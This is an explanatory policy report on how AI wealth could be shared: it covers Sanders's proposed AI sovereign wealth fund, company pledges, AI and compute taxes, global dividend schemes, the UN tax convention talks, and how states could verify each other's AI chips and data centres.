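In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of large AI companies for a public wealth fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. At 4%, a more cautious rate for a fund meant to last, each person would get about $820.

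The source of the cash is less clear. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on the dividends that companies pay to all their shareholders, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. As half-owner, the fund would receive $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total. If they paid out 1% of their value, each American would get about $205.

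The bill covers any company with $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, which is very little time for a company like Google that uses AI in most of its products. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. The summary mentions no such rule for companies that start abroad.

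Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that companies would also owe the government half of any shares they issued later. To raise $10 billion from investors, a company would have to issue about $20 billion of stock. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still lose money and need to raise enormous sums, so this rule would make their expansion far more expensive.

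Sanders wants the public to have some control over AI companies as well as a share of their money. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the tax scholars who designed the scheme, also values this voice inside the companies. But the commissioners would have to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency, and stopping a profitable but dangerous model would cut the dividend. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* raises a similar concern about the government's incentives. Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns at most 10% of any listed company.

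The bill had virtually no chance of passing Congress at the time, but public ownership has support elsewhere. President Trump has considered stakes that companies would give voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a public wealth fund. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Sanders thinks the version advocated by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is too weak because it would not let the public stop harmful projects. At 4% a year, each trillion dollars in a fund would pay every American about $118 annually.

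### What companies have promised

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company might readily agree while such profits were still unlikely. The proposal measures a windfall against world output, with a rough threshold of 1%, now about $1.2 trillion a year. If a company made $2 trillion in profit in a year and had promised 20% of everything above that threshold, it would owe $160 billion, or about $470 per American or $19 per person worldwide. But if two companies made $1 trillion each, neither would owe anything. The clause would therefore raise the most money if one company captured most of the gains, but that company would also have the most power to resist paying.

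In October 2026, Anthropic instead promised to give 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The plan still needs shareholders' approval, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). At the $965 billion valuation that AP gave in June, the first 5% is worth about $48 billion. A 4% return on that would pay each American less than $6 a year.

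If Anthropic's value grew tenfold and the board made every possible addition, each compounding on the last, the fund would hold 15% of the company. At 4%, that stake could pay about $170 per American. But the fund may not pay everyone. Anthropic lists donations to charities and direct payments to "specific populations" among the possible uses, and the fund would be a company that Anthropic owns.

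OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a larger stake, worth more than $100 billion according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit finances charitable work and has not promised a dividend. At 4%, the stake would yield about $12 per American or 50 cents per person worldwide. Pledges of this size could pay for a lot of research or retraining but are far too small to support whole populations.

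### The same sums per person

| Source and assumption | Yearly sum | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $2.2 billion | $6 | $0.26 |
| Chip tax of 20% on $100 billion of sales | $20 billion | $59 | $2.40 |
| Bridgewater's token tax, if $600 billion is a four-year total | $150 billion | $440 | $18 |
| The same tax, if $600 billion is yearly | $600 billion | $1,760 | $72 |
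| Sanders's fund, if companies pay dividends of 1% | $70 billion | $205 | $8 |
| Sanders's fund at a 4% payout | $280 billion | $820 | $34 |
| Anthropic's first 5%, at a 4% return | $1.9 billion | $6 | $0.23 |
| Extra 20% tax on $500 billion of AI profits | $100 billion | $290 | $12 |

None of the payments in the table comes close to a living income, even for Americans. Both the payments and the AI industry would have to grow many times over before a dividend could replace wages.

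If AI eliminates many jobs, the government would also have to use much of the new revenue to replace lost taxes before paying anyone a dividend. Taxes on workers provide around 84% of American federal revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. If AI pushed unemployment to 20%, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted, those taxes could fall by about a fifth. On federal revenue of roughly $5.2 trillion, the loss would be about $870 billion a year, more than the higher reading of Bridgewater's estimate. Many forecasters don't expect unemployment to rise that much.

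### What happened in Alaska

Alaska has saved part of its oil income in the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. The fund now holds over $89 billion, and each resident received $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Sanders's bill.

Sanders uses Alaska as a precedent, but Alaska's fund is much larger per person. It holds roughly $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 or so residents, while Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American. Alaska's 2025 dividend was still only $1,000, less than 1% of the fund's value, because the legislature spends most of what it withdraws from the fund on public services. Congress would face the same choice between services and dividends, since the Sanders bill lets it spend the payout on health care, education and housing as well as on direct payments.

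The evidence on how people respond to the payments is fairly reassuring. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no overall effect on employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found 14% more police incidents involving alcohol or drugs on the day after the payment, but fewer property crimes in the following weeks and little change over the whole year. These results are good evidence about a modest yearly cheque, but they can't show how people would behave if a dividend replaced their wages.

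### The case against taxing an input

Most objections to chip and token taxes start from the fact that businesses use AI to make other things. Suppose a firm can do a job with AI for $80 or in some other way for $100. A 35% tax raises the price of AI to $108, so the firm chooses the other way. The economy uses $20 more in resources than necessary, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would cost the firm the same whichever method it chose, so it would still choose the cheaper one. Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this in 1971. Under fairly strict assumptions, a government that can tax consumption and pure profits as it likes should not tax inputs.

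Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that an AI tax cannot both slow AI much and raise much money, because a tax that discourages AI use also shrinks its own base. Casar wants a token tax to do both. The tax policy director of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes AI taxes altogether, arguing in Al-Ittihad's *ضرائب الذكاء الاصطناعي.. خرافة «اليسار»* that workers' share of national income has stayed near 70% for almost a century, so new machines have not made them poorer. That is a useful answer to people who say automation always hurts workers, but weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of their work.

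The example looks different if the person who could be hired to do the job instead would otherwise be unemployed. The wage then overstates what society gives up by hiring them, and the tax may waste nothing. This is the strongest argument for Casar's tax, but it depends on unemployment that has not happened yet.

Bridgewater also replies that the tax system already favours machines. An American employer pays payroll tax of up to 7.65% on wages. At that rate, a worker who earns $75 costs the firm almost $81, so AI that does the same work for $80 is cheaper only because of the tax. An equal tax on AI would correct this, though cutting payroll taxes would do so without making AI more expensive. But Cato's director argues that capital and labour already face similar top tax rates of about 40%, which would leave little to correct.

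Danger can justify a higher tax rate. If each $80 of AI use imposed an expected $28 of harm on other people, its true cost would be $108, and a 35% tax would lead the firm to the right choice. But a flat tax on tokens applies the same rate to translating a menu as to helping design a virus. Much of the danger comes from training new frontier models, so a tax on very large training runs would target it better. That tax would also be an unreliable source of income, because it would raise less money if it succeeded in discouraging those runs.

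Scarcity rent is the strongest reason to tax compute. In the invented market from earlier, competing suppliers sell 80 units at their cost of 20. A tax of 20 per unit raises the price to 40 and cuts use to 60 units. It collects 1,200 but costs buyers 1,400. If a cap or shortage already limits supply to 40 units, the price is 60, and the same tax leaves price and use unchanged. It collects 800, all from the sellers' extra income. A shortage of memory chips might justify such a tax for a while, but high profits encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and a tax they expected to last would weaken that incentive.

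### Taxing profits instead

Governments can also tax rent without taxing the input. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips and earns $110 million from them a year later, just enough to give its investors the 10% they require. The government taxes profit at 20% but lets the company deduct the chips immediately. The deduction saves the company $20 million in tax on its other income, so the chips effectively cost it $80 million. A year later, the company pays 20% of the $110 million in tax and keeps $88 million, which is still a 10% return on $80 million, so the tax has not made the investment less attractive.

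If the chips bring in $150 million instead, the government gives up $20 million at first and collects $30 million later. In effect, it gets 20% of the extra profit.

Immediate deductions may also explain why people disagree so much about what AI companies pay now. A tax scholar in GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert: How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* complains that they pay almost no tax, while Cato's director calls the immediate deduction of investment fair. A company that keeps expanding can deduct each year's investment and owe very little for a long time. A profit tax therefore slows growth less than a token tax, but it raises money later. Amodei has suggested taxes on relevant companies and a higher capital gains tax to finance a basic income.

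The standard advice may not hold if AI systems eventually run much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that the usual tax bases may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in a Brookings Institution paper that taxes on human consumption may then raise too little, because autonomous AI systems would use a growing share of resources. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. If untaxed AI capital grew by 30% a year, a dollar left alone would become $1.30, so a government would take it now only if it valued a dollar next year at less than 77 cents today. A country whose people urgently needed income would set a higher rate than one that could wait.

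### Why data centres might leave

The owners of data centres can build elsewhere, which limits how much a single country can tax compute. Suppose a data centre would earn $100 million a year above its costs in country A, but $90 million in country B, which has a less reliable grid. If B charges no tax and A charges more than $10 million a year, the owner will build in B and A will collect nothing.

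Governments often compete for data centres by paying them to come. Some American states offer grants and other incentives, and Cato's director wants to abolish these along with federal subsidies for the industry.

A token tax mostly avoids this race because it applies where customers use AI, wherever the chips are. An American customer would pay the same tax on tokens from Texas as on those from Malaysia. Papernotes' *Token Taxes*, a summary of the paper by Irwin and colleagues, emphasises that the tax would also let countries without data centres collect money. Multinational companies could still buy tokens through a foreign subsidiary and send the results home, so tax officials would need access to the sellers' records abroad.

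States could agree on a minimum rate for taxes on chips or electricity. If A and B both promise to charge at least $15 million, A can charge up to $25 million and keep the data centre. But if the data centre would earn $70 million tax-free in a third country that has not signed, it will move there once A charges more than $30 million and B more than $20 million. The countries that make chips could raise these limits by refusing to supply data centres in countries that undercut the minimum, much as Belfield proposes withholding chips from countries that ignore safety rules.

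More than 130 countries made a similar agreement about profits in 2021. If a large multinational pays only 9% tax in one country, other governments can collect the missing 6% to bring it up to 15%. The first country then gains little by keeping its rate low, because doing so mostly gives revenue to other governments. But after American opposition, the participants exempted American multinationals from the agreement's main cross-border charges in January 2026. Since American companies own most of the world's AI compute, a minimum tax on compute with the same exemption would be nearly useless.

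Country B also has a good reason to refuse an agreement. Without one, it can attract the data centre whenever A's tax goes above $10 million. An agreement would keep the data centre in A and let A collect $15 million more than before. B would probably sign only if A gave it part of that money.

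## Would people in countries without much compute be paid?

Most plans for an AI dividend would pay the citizens of the country where the AI companies are based. Sanders's fund and Plan A's dividend, for example, would go to Americans. But AI companies trained their models on writing from all over the world, and the people who lose work to those models may live anywhere.

Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, describes how the losses could reach poor countries. For decades, companies have moved work to places with low wages. If machines become cheaper than even the lowest-paid workers, companies may bring that work home. The poor country would lose the wages, while the savings would go to foreign shareholders and the governments that tax them. Yelizarova cites a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which developing countries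 other than China would get only $1.7 trillion, or 11%. The amounts are out of date, but a very uneven split still looks likely.

### Two proposals for a global fund

Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend, meaning regular payments to people in every country from a wealth fund held for humanity. The fund would start with the poorest communities and expand as it grew. Starting with fewer people would allow larger payments. Divided among everyone in the world, $200 billion a year would provide $24 each, but divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, it would provide about $290 each. That is a quarter of the World Bank's upper limit on average income for a low-income country.

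Yelizarova also wants people to have a lasting legal right to the money. Alaska's legislature can cut its dividend in a bad year, whereas tribal law protects the $3,000 to $6,000 that the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members twice a year from casino revenue. A right that people can sell is riskier. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became very rich. A global fund could avoid this by not letting people sell their claims. It is much less clear which court would enforce a Bangladeshi farmer's claim on a fund that mostly held American shares.

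The money could come from shares bought early in AI companies, from fees on large firms that automate away much of their workforce, or from national taxes that governments pass on. Yelizarova acknowledges that each has weaknesses. Nobody knows which companies will make the profits, AI companies would have to agree among themselves to charge the fees, and governments already find it hard to tax powerful industries for their own citizens' benefit, let alone for foreigners'. The hope is that a crisis will change what is possible, as the Depression and the Second World War did before 44 countries agreed on a new monetary system at Bretton Woods in 1944. But a crisis could just as easily lead governments to spend the money on their own unemployed, because they can vote.

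Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* answers Sanders more directly. The campaign group accepts his argument that AI companies have profited from a public resource, and points out that the public in question is the whole world. Its Global AI Commons Fund would combine several charges, including:

- 10–15% of an AI developer's revenue above $1 billion a year
- a tax on AI chips when the manufacturer first sells them
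- a royalty for training commercial models on public or scraped human writing.

A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $4.9 billion at the 10% rate. Equal Right expects the revenue levy to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at the industry's current size. If it raised $50 billion, each person in the world would get $6.

Equal Right leaves open whether the payments would be made at state, national or global level, and that choice largely determines whether people in countries without much compute would be paid. If each country collects the levy from its own companies and pays its own citizens, most of the money stays in the United States. No international body can tax companies, so a global fund would need Congress to send American tax revenue abroad.

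### Chips, access or money

Governments could also share AI itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing with different risks and costs.

| What is shared | Examples | Main security risk | Cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means to develop AI | Shared computing centres, cloud credits, data, training for engineers | Recipients could train dangerous models, and more developers would join the race | Scarce chips and possibly part of a technical lead |
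| Access to AI systems | Subsidised or cheaper use, models that anyone can download | Criminals or hostile states could misuse the systems | Subsidies and lost sales |
| Money | Cash payments, company shares, a global fund | Little direct risk | Profits or taxes that the donor could spend at home |

Cloud credits are safer to share than physical chips because the provider can check what users are doing and cut them off, but this also makes recipients dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that a government that runs its public services on foreign AI might have to accept unrelated demands to keep them running. Chips are also of limited use without internet access and skilled researchers. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

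Providing access to finished systems reaches more people at lower cost. At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. A company could charge less in poor countries, but customers in rich ones might disguise their location to get the lower price. Subsidies may also be unnecessary, since prices have fallen quickly and people in over 150 countries have downloaded free models. But free models bring the worst security problem, because a developer who discovers that one is dangerous cannot take it back.

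Money is the safest of the three to share and the most useful to the recipient, who can spend it on medicine or school fees as easily as on AI. A government might spend it on chips, but export controls would still apply. Donors get little in return, however, because a cash payment doesn't build a market for American companies the way cheap access to American AI does. Even the sums that governments have offered for AI are small. The United States pledged $100 million through a partnership for developing countries, a little over one cent for each person in the world.

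Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing on these terms to strengthen the United States and China, because poorer countries will have to choose one of them as a supplier. They point out that earlier promises did little for most poor countries. Those that supplied genetic material for medical research usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, and few poor countries have gained much from the principle that space exploration should benefit everyone. They suggest that poorer countries bargain together, perhaps led by India, which is OpenAI's second-largest market. India probably has some leverage, but a group of countries that bought very little AI would have much less unless India bargained on their behalf.

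Some of the same researchers have since tried to reconcile sharing with safety in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Redistribution is easy to combine with such measures, but technology transfer is compatible with them only if somebody can monitor how recipients use the technology. That monitoring would leave recipients with less independence than they hoped to gain.

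### Does everyone have a claim to AI wealth?

The most common argument for a global payment is that everybody helped to make AI. Equal Right compares AI companies to an oil firm that extracts wealth from land where a community has always lived. But unlike oil, a book is still there after a model has trained on it. People also contributed very unequally, so a royalty based on each person's contribution would go mainly to prolific writers in rich countries, and the third of the world's population without reliable internet access would get almost nothing.

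Equal payments need a different basis, and Yelizarova finds one in the centuries of shared knowledge that AI builds on. Nobody alive invented algebra or the English language, so nobody has a special right to the income from them. But a baker also relies on inherited knowledge and owes humanity no royalty, so it seems a weak basis for a claim on ordinary business income. It is a better basis for a claim on profits far above the return investors needed to fund the work, since those profits depend less on anyone's effort or risk.

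Yelizarova also suggests a trade in which AI companies get the broad copyright exemptions they want and the public gets an income. That could work within one country, but it is harder between countries because copyright law is national. The US government can exempt American companies without Kenya's consent.

Another argument for paying people in these countries is that they share the risks of AI. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, people would die in countries that had no say in building the system. People who impose a danger on others normally owe them something, but $24 a year is poor compensation for a risk of death. If the danger is serious, this argument supports giving people a say in the safety rules at least as strongly as it supports paying them.

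Countries could also ask to be compensated for restraint. Every member of Scher's treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, and if the limits created scarcity rent, a member without chips could reasonably ask for a share. This is probably the soundest claim, because it is an ordinary exchange and requires no theory of who owns human knowledge. But it depends on states agreeing to a limit, and the United States could answer that a country too poor to train a frontier model gives up little by promising not to train one.

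Investors have a claim too, since they paid for the chips and could have lost their whole investment. If foreigners could take a large share of any profits, investors would put in less money. This objection is strong against a sudden seizure of shares, but weaker against a tax on scarcity rent or a promise that companies make before the profits arrive, as the Windfall Clause proposed.

The host country's claim is harder to answer. American taxpayers help pay for data centres, and if AI put many Americans out of work, Congress would naturally help them first. One can reply that a dollar does more good in a much poorer country, but people there cannot vote in American elections.

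Corrupt officials might also take the money. Dennis and colleagues warn that governments may divert payments, but that paying individuals directly lets outsiders decide how resources are divided within a country. If officials stole 30% of a $100 payment, the recipient would still get $70, so theft alone is mostly a reason to find a better way to deliver the money. The objection is much stronger if the stolen money helps an abusive government stay in power.

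Most rich countries already give less aid than they promised. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD members exceeded that target. A fund that owned shares would have an advantage over aid because it would not depend on a new vote every year. But legislators would still have to vote to create it, and could later vote to take it back.

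### Equal shares, need or loss?

Suppose a fund has $10 billion to divide between a rich country and a poor one, each with 50 million people. Average income was $50,000 in the rich country and $1,000 in the poor one. AI has cut it by 4% ($2,000) in the rich country and by 10% ($100) in the poor one.

| Rule | Each person in the rich country | Share of income | Each person in the poor country | Share of income |
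|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $100 | 0.2% | $100 | 10% |
| Poorest first | $0 | 0% | $200 | 20% |
| In proportion to dollars lost | $190 | 0.4% | $10 | 1% |
| In proportion to the percentage lost | $57 | 0.1% | $143 | 14% |

Compensation is normally proportional to the dollars lost. Here, people in the rich country would receive twenty times as much under that rule, even though AI has hurt the poor country more relative to its income. Any rule based on loss would also be hard to apply, because officials would have to estimate what people would have earned without AI. If a company decides never to build a factory in Ethiopia because robots at home are cheaper, the missing jobs will not appear in Ethiopia's statistics.

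Paying the poorest first does the most good per dollar but gives voters in the donor country nothing. Equal payments to everyone are the easiest to administer, since the fund only has to verify who is alive, and no government can gain by exaggerating its losses. They would also make a large difference to poor people. But they are only a little easier to defend in Washington than paying the poorest first, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population and would receive about four cents of each dollar.

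Dennis and colleagues also mention equal shares for states, but they don't choose among the rules. Forethought's plan uses this rule for half of the 10% that it sets aside for all countries in good standing. On a profit of $100 billion, that half is $5 billion, or about $26 million for each of about 190 countries. That would be about $65 per person in a country of 400,000 people and two cents per person in a country of 1.4 billion. Small states would have good reason to insist on this rule, and each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as India does.

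### What the seabed promise has paid

States have already promised to share the mineral wealth of the deep seabed with all of humanity. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the ocean floor outside national territories to be the common heritage of humankind. Parts of this floor are covered with nodules that contain manganese, cobalt and other metals. Under the convention, companies need permission from the International Seabed Authority to mine them, and the Authority must share the proceeds fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

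The United States and other industrial countries objected to the mining terms, so negotiators rewrote them in 1994. They removed the duty to transfer mining technology, the limits on production and the obligation of member states to finance the Authority's own mining company. They also gave the largest economies more power to block decisions. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. By 2026 the Authority had 172 members, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

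The Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute so far because it has not approved any commercial mining, and its members still disagree about how to share the benefits, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). Companies pay fees to explore, but those go towards running the Authority. In Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*, a campaigner counts more than 30 open disputes in the draft mining rules. Another annual session ended in summer 2026 without agreement on the rules, and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium on mining.

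Meanwhile, the United States has created its own way for American companies to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, after President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to speed up permits, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that a country outside the convention still has a duty under customary law to prevent pollution, but treats that duty as separate from the bargain over who gets the minerals. Similarly, international law might oblige a country outside an AI treaty to avoid harming others but leave it free to keep all the money.

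The seabed precedent is discouraging, but it is an imperfect comparison. Seabed mining has never become a commercial industry, so the Authority would have had little to share even with perfect rules, whereas AI companies already have large revenues. In other ways, sharing the proceeds of AI is harder, because private companies already own the chips and models, while nobody owned the seabed nodules when states declared them common property. The 1994 changes are also a warning, because poorer countries gave up much of what they had won and the United States still stayed out.

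### What the UN tax talks could deliver

Poorer countries could tax what AI companies earn from people who live there, instead of waiting for a share of American revenue. Existing rules make this difficult because most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or another fixed base there. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. An AI company that sells subscriptions over the internet is in the same position.

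Some governments have taxed foreign digital companies' revenue instead. Kenya, which has no tax treaty with the United States, introduced a 1.5% tax in 2021 and later replaced it with one that has an effective rate of 3%. In a recent fiscal year the two taxes together raised $12 million, or about 20 cents per Kenyan. Other countries have withdrawn similar taxes under American pressure.

African governments, led by Nigeria, pushed for a tax convention at the United Nations, where they have more influence than in the OECD. Only eight countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, voted against the terms for the negotiations, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The United States walked out in February 2025, but every other UN member has continued to take part, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*.

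The most important text for AI is a draft UN protocol on cross-border services, published in July 2026. It would let a country tax automated digital services based on where the users are or where their data comes from, even if the seller has no office there. The draft defines these as services delivered online with minimal human involvement and lists cloud computing as an example (EY, *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026). A chatbot subscription would probably qualify. In August, governments asked for the protocol to cover AI (Pinner, *Nations Want AI Covered In UN Tax Pact's Services Protocol*, 2026).

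The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank. It also lets a company choose to pay tax on its profit instead of its revenue. Suppose an AI company sells $100 million of subscriptions in a country that charges 3% on revenue or 30% on profit. The revenue tax is $3 million. If the company makes a 10% profit on those sales and the country may tax all of it, the profit tax is also $3 million. If the company is losing money, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly still were in mid-2026, it could choose the profit tax and pay nothing.

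A profitable group could get a similar result by leaving little profit in the subsidiary that sells the service, a weakness identified in ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*. The draft protocol calls only for a "reasonable allocation" of profits, which leaves a lot of room for disputes between tax officials and companies.

Negotiators have also not decided how the protocol would affect existing tax treaties. Those treaties cover 81% of the world's imports of services, so a protocol that applied only where no treaty exists would change little overall. For low-income countries, treaties cover only 11% of these imports. But a country without treaties can already tax foreign services as it likes, and signing the protocol would limit the rates it could charge.

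In return, a poor country would get a promise that the company's home government will subtract the tax paid there from the company's tax bill at home. Otherwise the company would pay tax twice and might pass the cost on to its customers. If Kenya and France both signed, for example, a French AI company could deduct what it paid in Kenya from its French tax bill. The United States wouldn't have to allow this deduction unless it also signed, so Kenyans who used American AI might end up paying much of the tax themselves.

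The main convention's support for countries' right to tax has weakened during the talks. The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), from January, recognised a right to tax for every country where companies have markets or earn revenue. By the session that opened in Nairobi on 30 November, Pakistan was warning that the revised text granted no such right, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page that the campaign group updates during the talks. Kenya, on behalf of the African countries, presented new wording that would restore a commitment to the right to tax.

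Three more sessions are due in 2027 before the text goes to the General Assembly in September. Developing countries have enough votes to adopt it by simple majority. But the United Nations cannot make anyone comply, and Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* reports fears that rich and poor countries will apply different rules to the same companies. Countries in the OECD's tax forum have also asked it to plan more work of its own on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

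If the talks succeed, more governments will be able to tax AI sales with less fear of acting alone. They could spend the money on a dividend, though the drafts wouldn't require it. Each country's revenue would depend on how much AI it buys. If residents of a country of 50 million people spent $500 million a year on foreign AI, a 3% tax would raise $15 million, or 30 cents per person. A country whose factories closed because robots elsewhere were cheaper could lose far more than that in wages, and the convention would give it no right to tax the factories that replaced them.

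## Could states check each other's use of chips?

Treaties, cartels, permits and shared funds all need governments to trust figures that other governments report. Researchers call checking those figures verification. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding the chips that already exist, and confirming that known chips follow the rules. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task its rivals do worst, so cameras in every known data centre achieve little if it can run a hidden one. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nevertheless focused mostly on known data centres.

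### Tracking new chips

Few factories make AI chips, so inspectors would start there. They would count the processors leaving the fabrication plant and compare the total with the number that arrive for packaging. Each finished chip would get an identity that is hard to copy and an entry in a registry. Its owner would report every sale and move, and inspectors would make surprise visits to check that chips were at their registered locations. The entry would stay open until a witness saw the chip destroyed.

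Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If a share p of the entries is false and they check k entries at random, then

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the entries in a chip registry are false, checking 3,200 entries at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. The chance is about the same whether the registry lists one million chips or 20 million, but in the larger registry 0.1% is 20,000 chips, which is enough for a serious training run.

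Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by answering from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

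Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to split one training run across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking to work. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and governments could stop production at any untracked plant, as Scher's proposed treaty would.

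That confidence rests mostly on the concentration of production at TSMC and its suppliers, which makes chips easy to track. Huawei has a separate supply chain, and inspectors could enter its factories only with Beijing's permission. The concentration therefore helps least with China, the country Washington would most want to check.

### Finding the chips that already exist

A registry of new chips does not cover the millions already in use. Governments would declare most of these when joining an agreement, and inspectors would then look for undeclared chips.

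Sales records are a good start, since public sources already link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's data to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small but known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The figures are estimates that Epoch AI compiled from company accounts and analysts' reports, not lists of serial numbers, and its total for China excludes smuggled chips.

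Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources had located facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. That percentage seems to come from an older, smaller total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. Epoch AI has since searched much more widely, and its *Data Centers* now covers 96 sites. Its *Methodology* estimates that it had located about 46% of the AI compute in use by 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

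A small research group with no legal powers roughly tripled its coverage of data centres in about a year. But most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where companies announce their data centres and file public permits for them.

Epoch AI's researchers begin with news reports, permits and company statements, then buy satellite images of the area. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. From the number and size of the cooling fans, they estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers draw. They then divide by the power that each chip and its server need to estimate the number of chips. The power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times out of five. The images can also be used to check companies' claims. The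 Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official announcements and found that they did not always match.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation, as in earlier examples, and uses the strictest of the proposed caps.

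| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres this large or larger, worldwide | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 4 weeks |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9–10 months |

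The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to determine the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, so even some large sites are easy to overlook.

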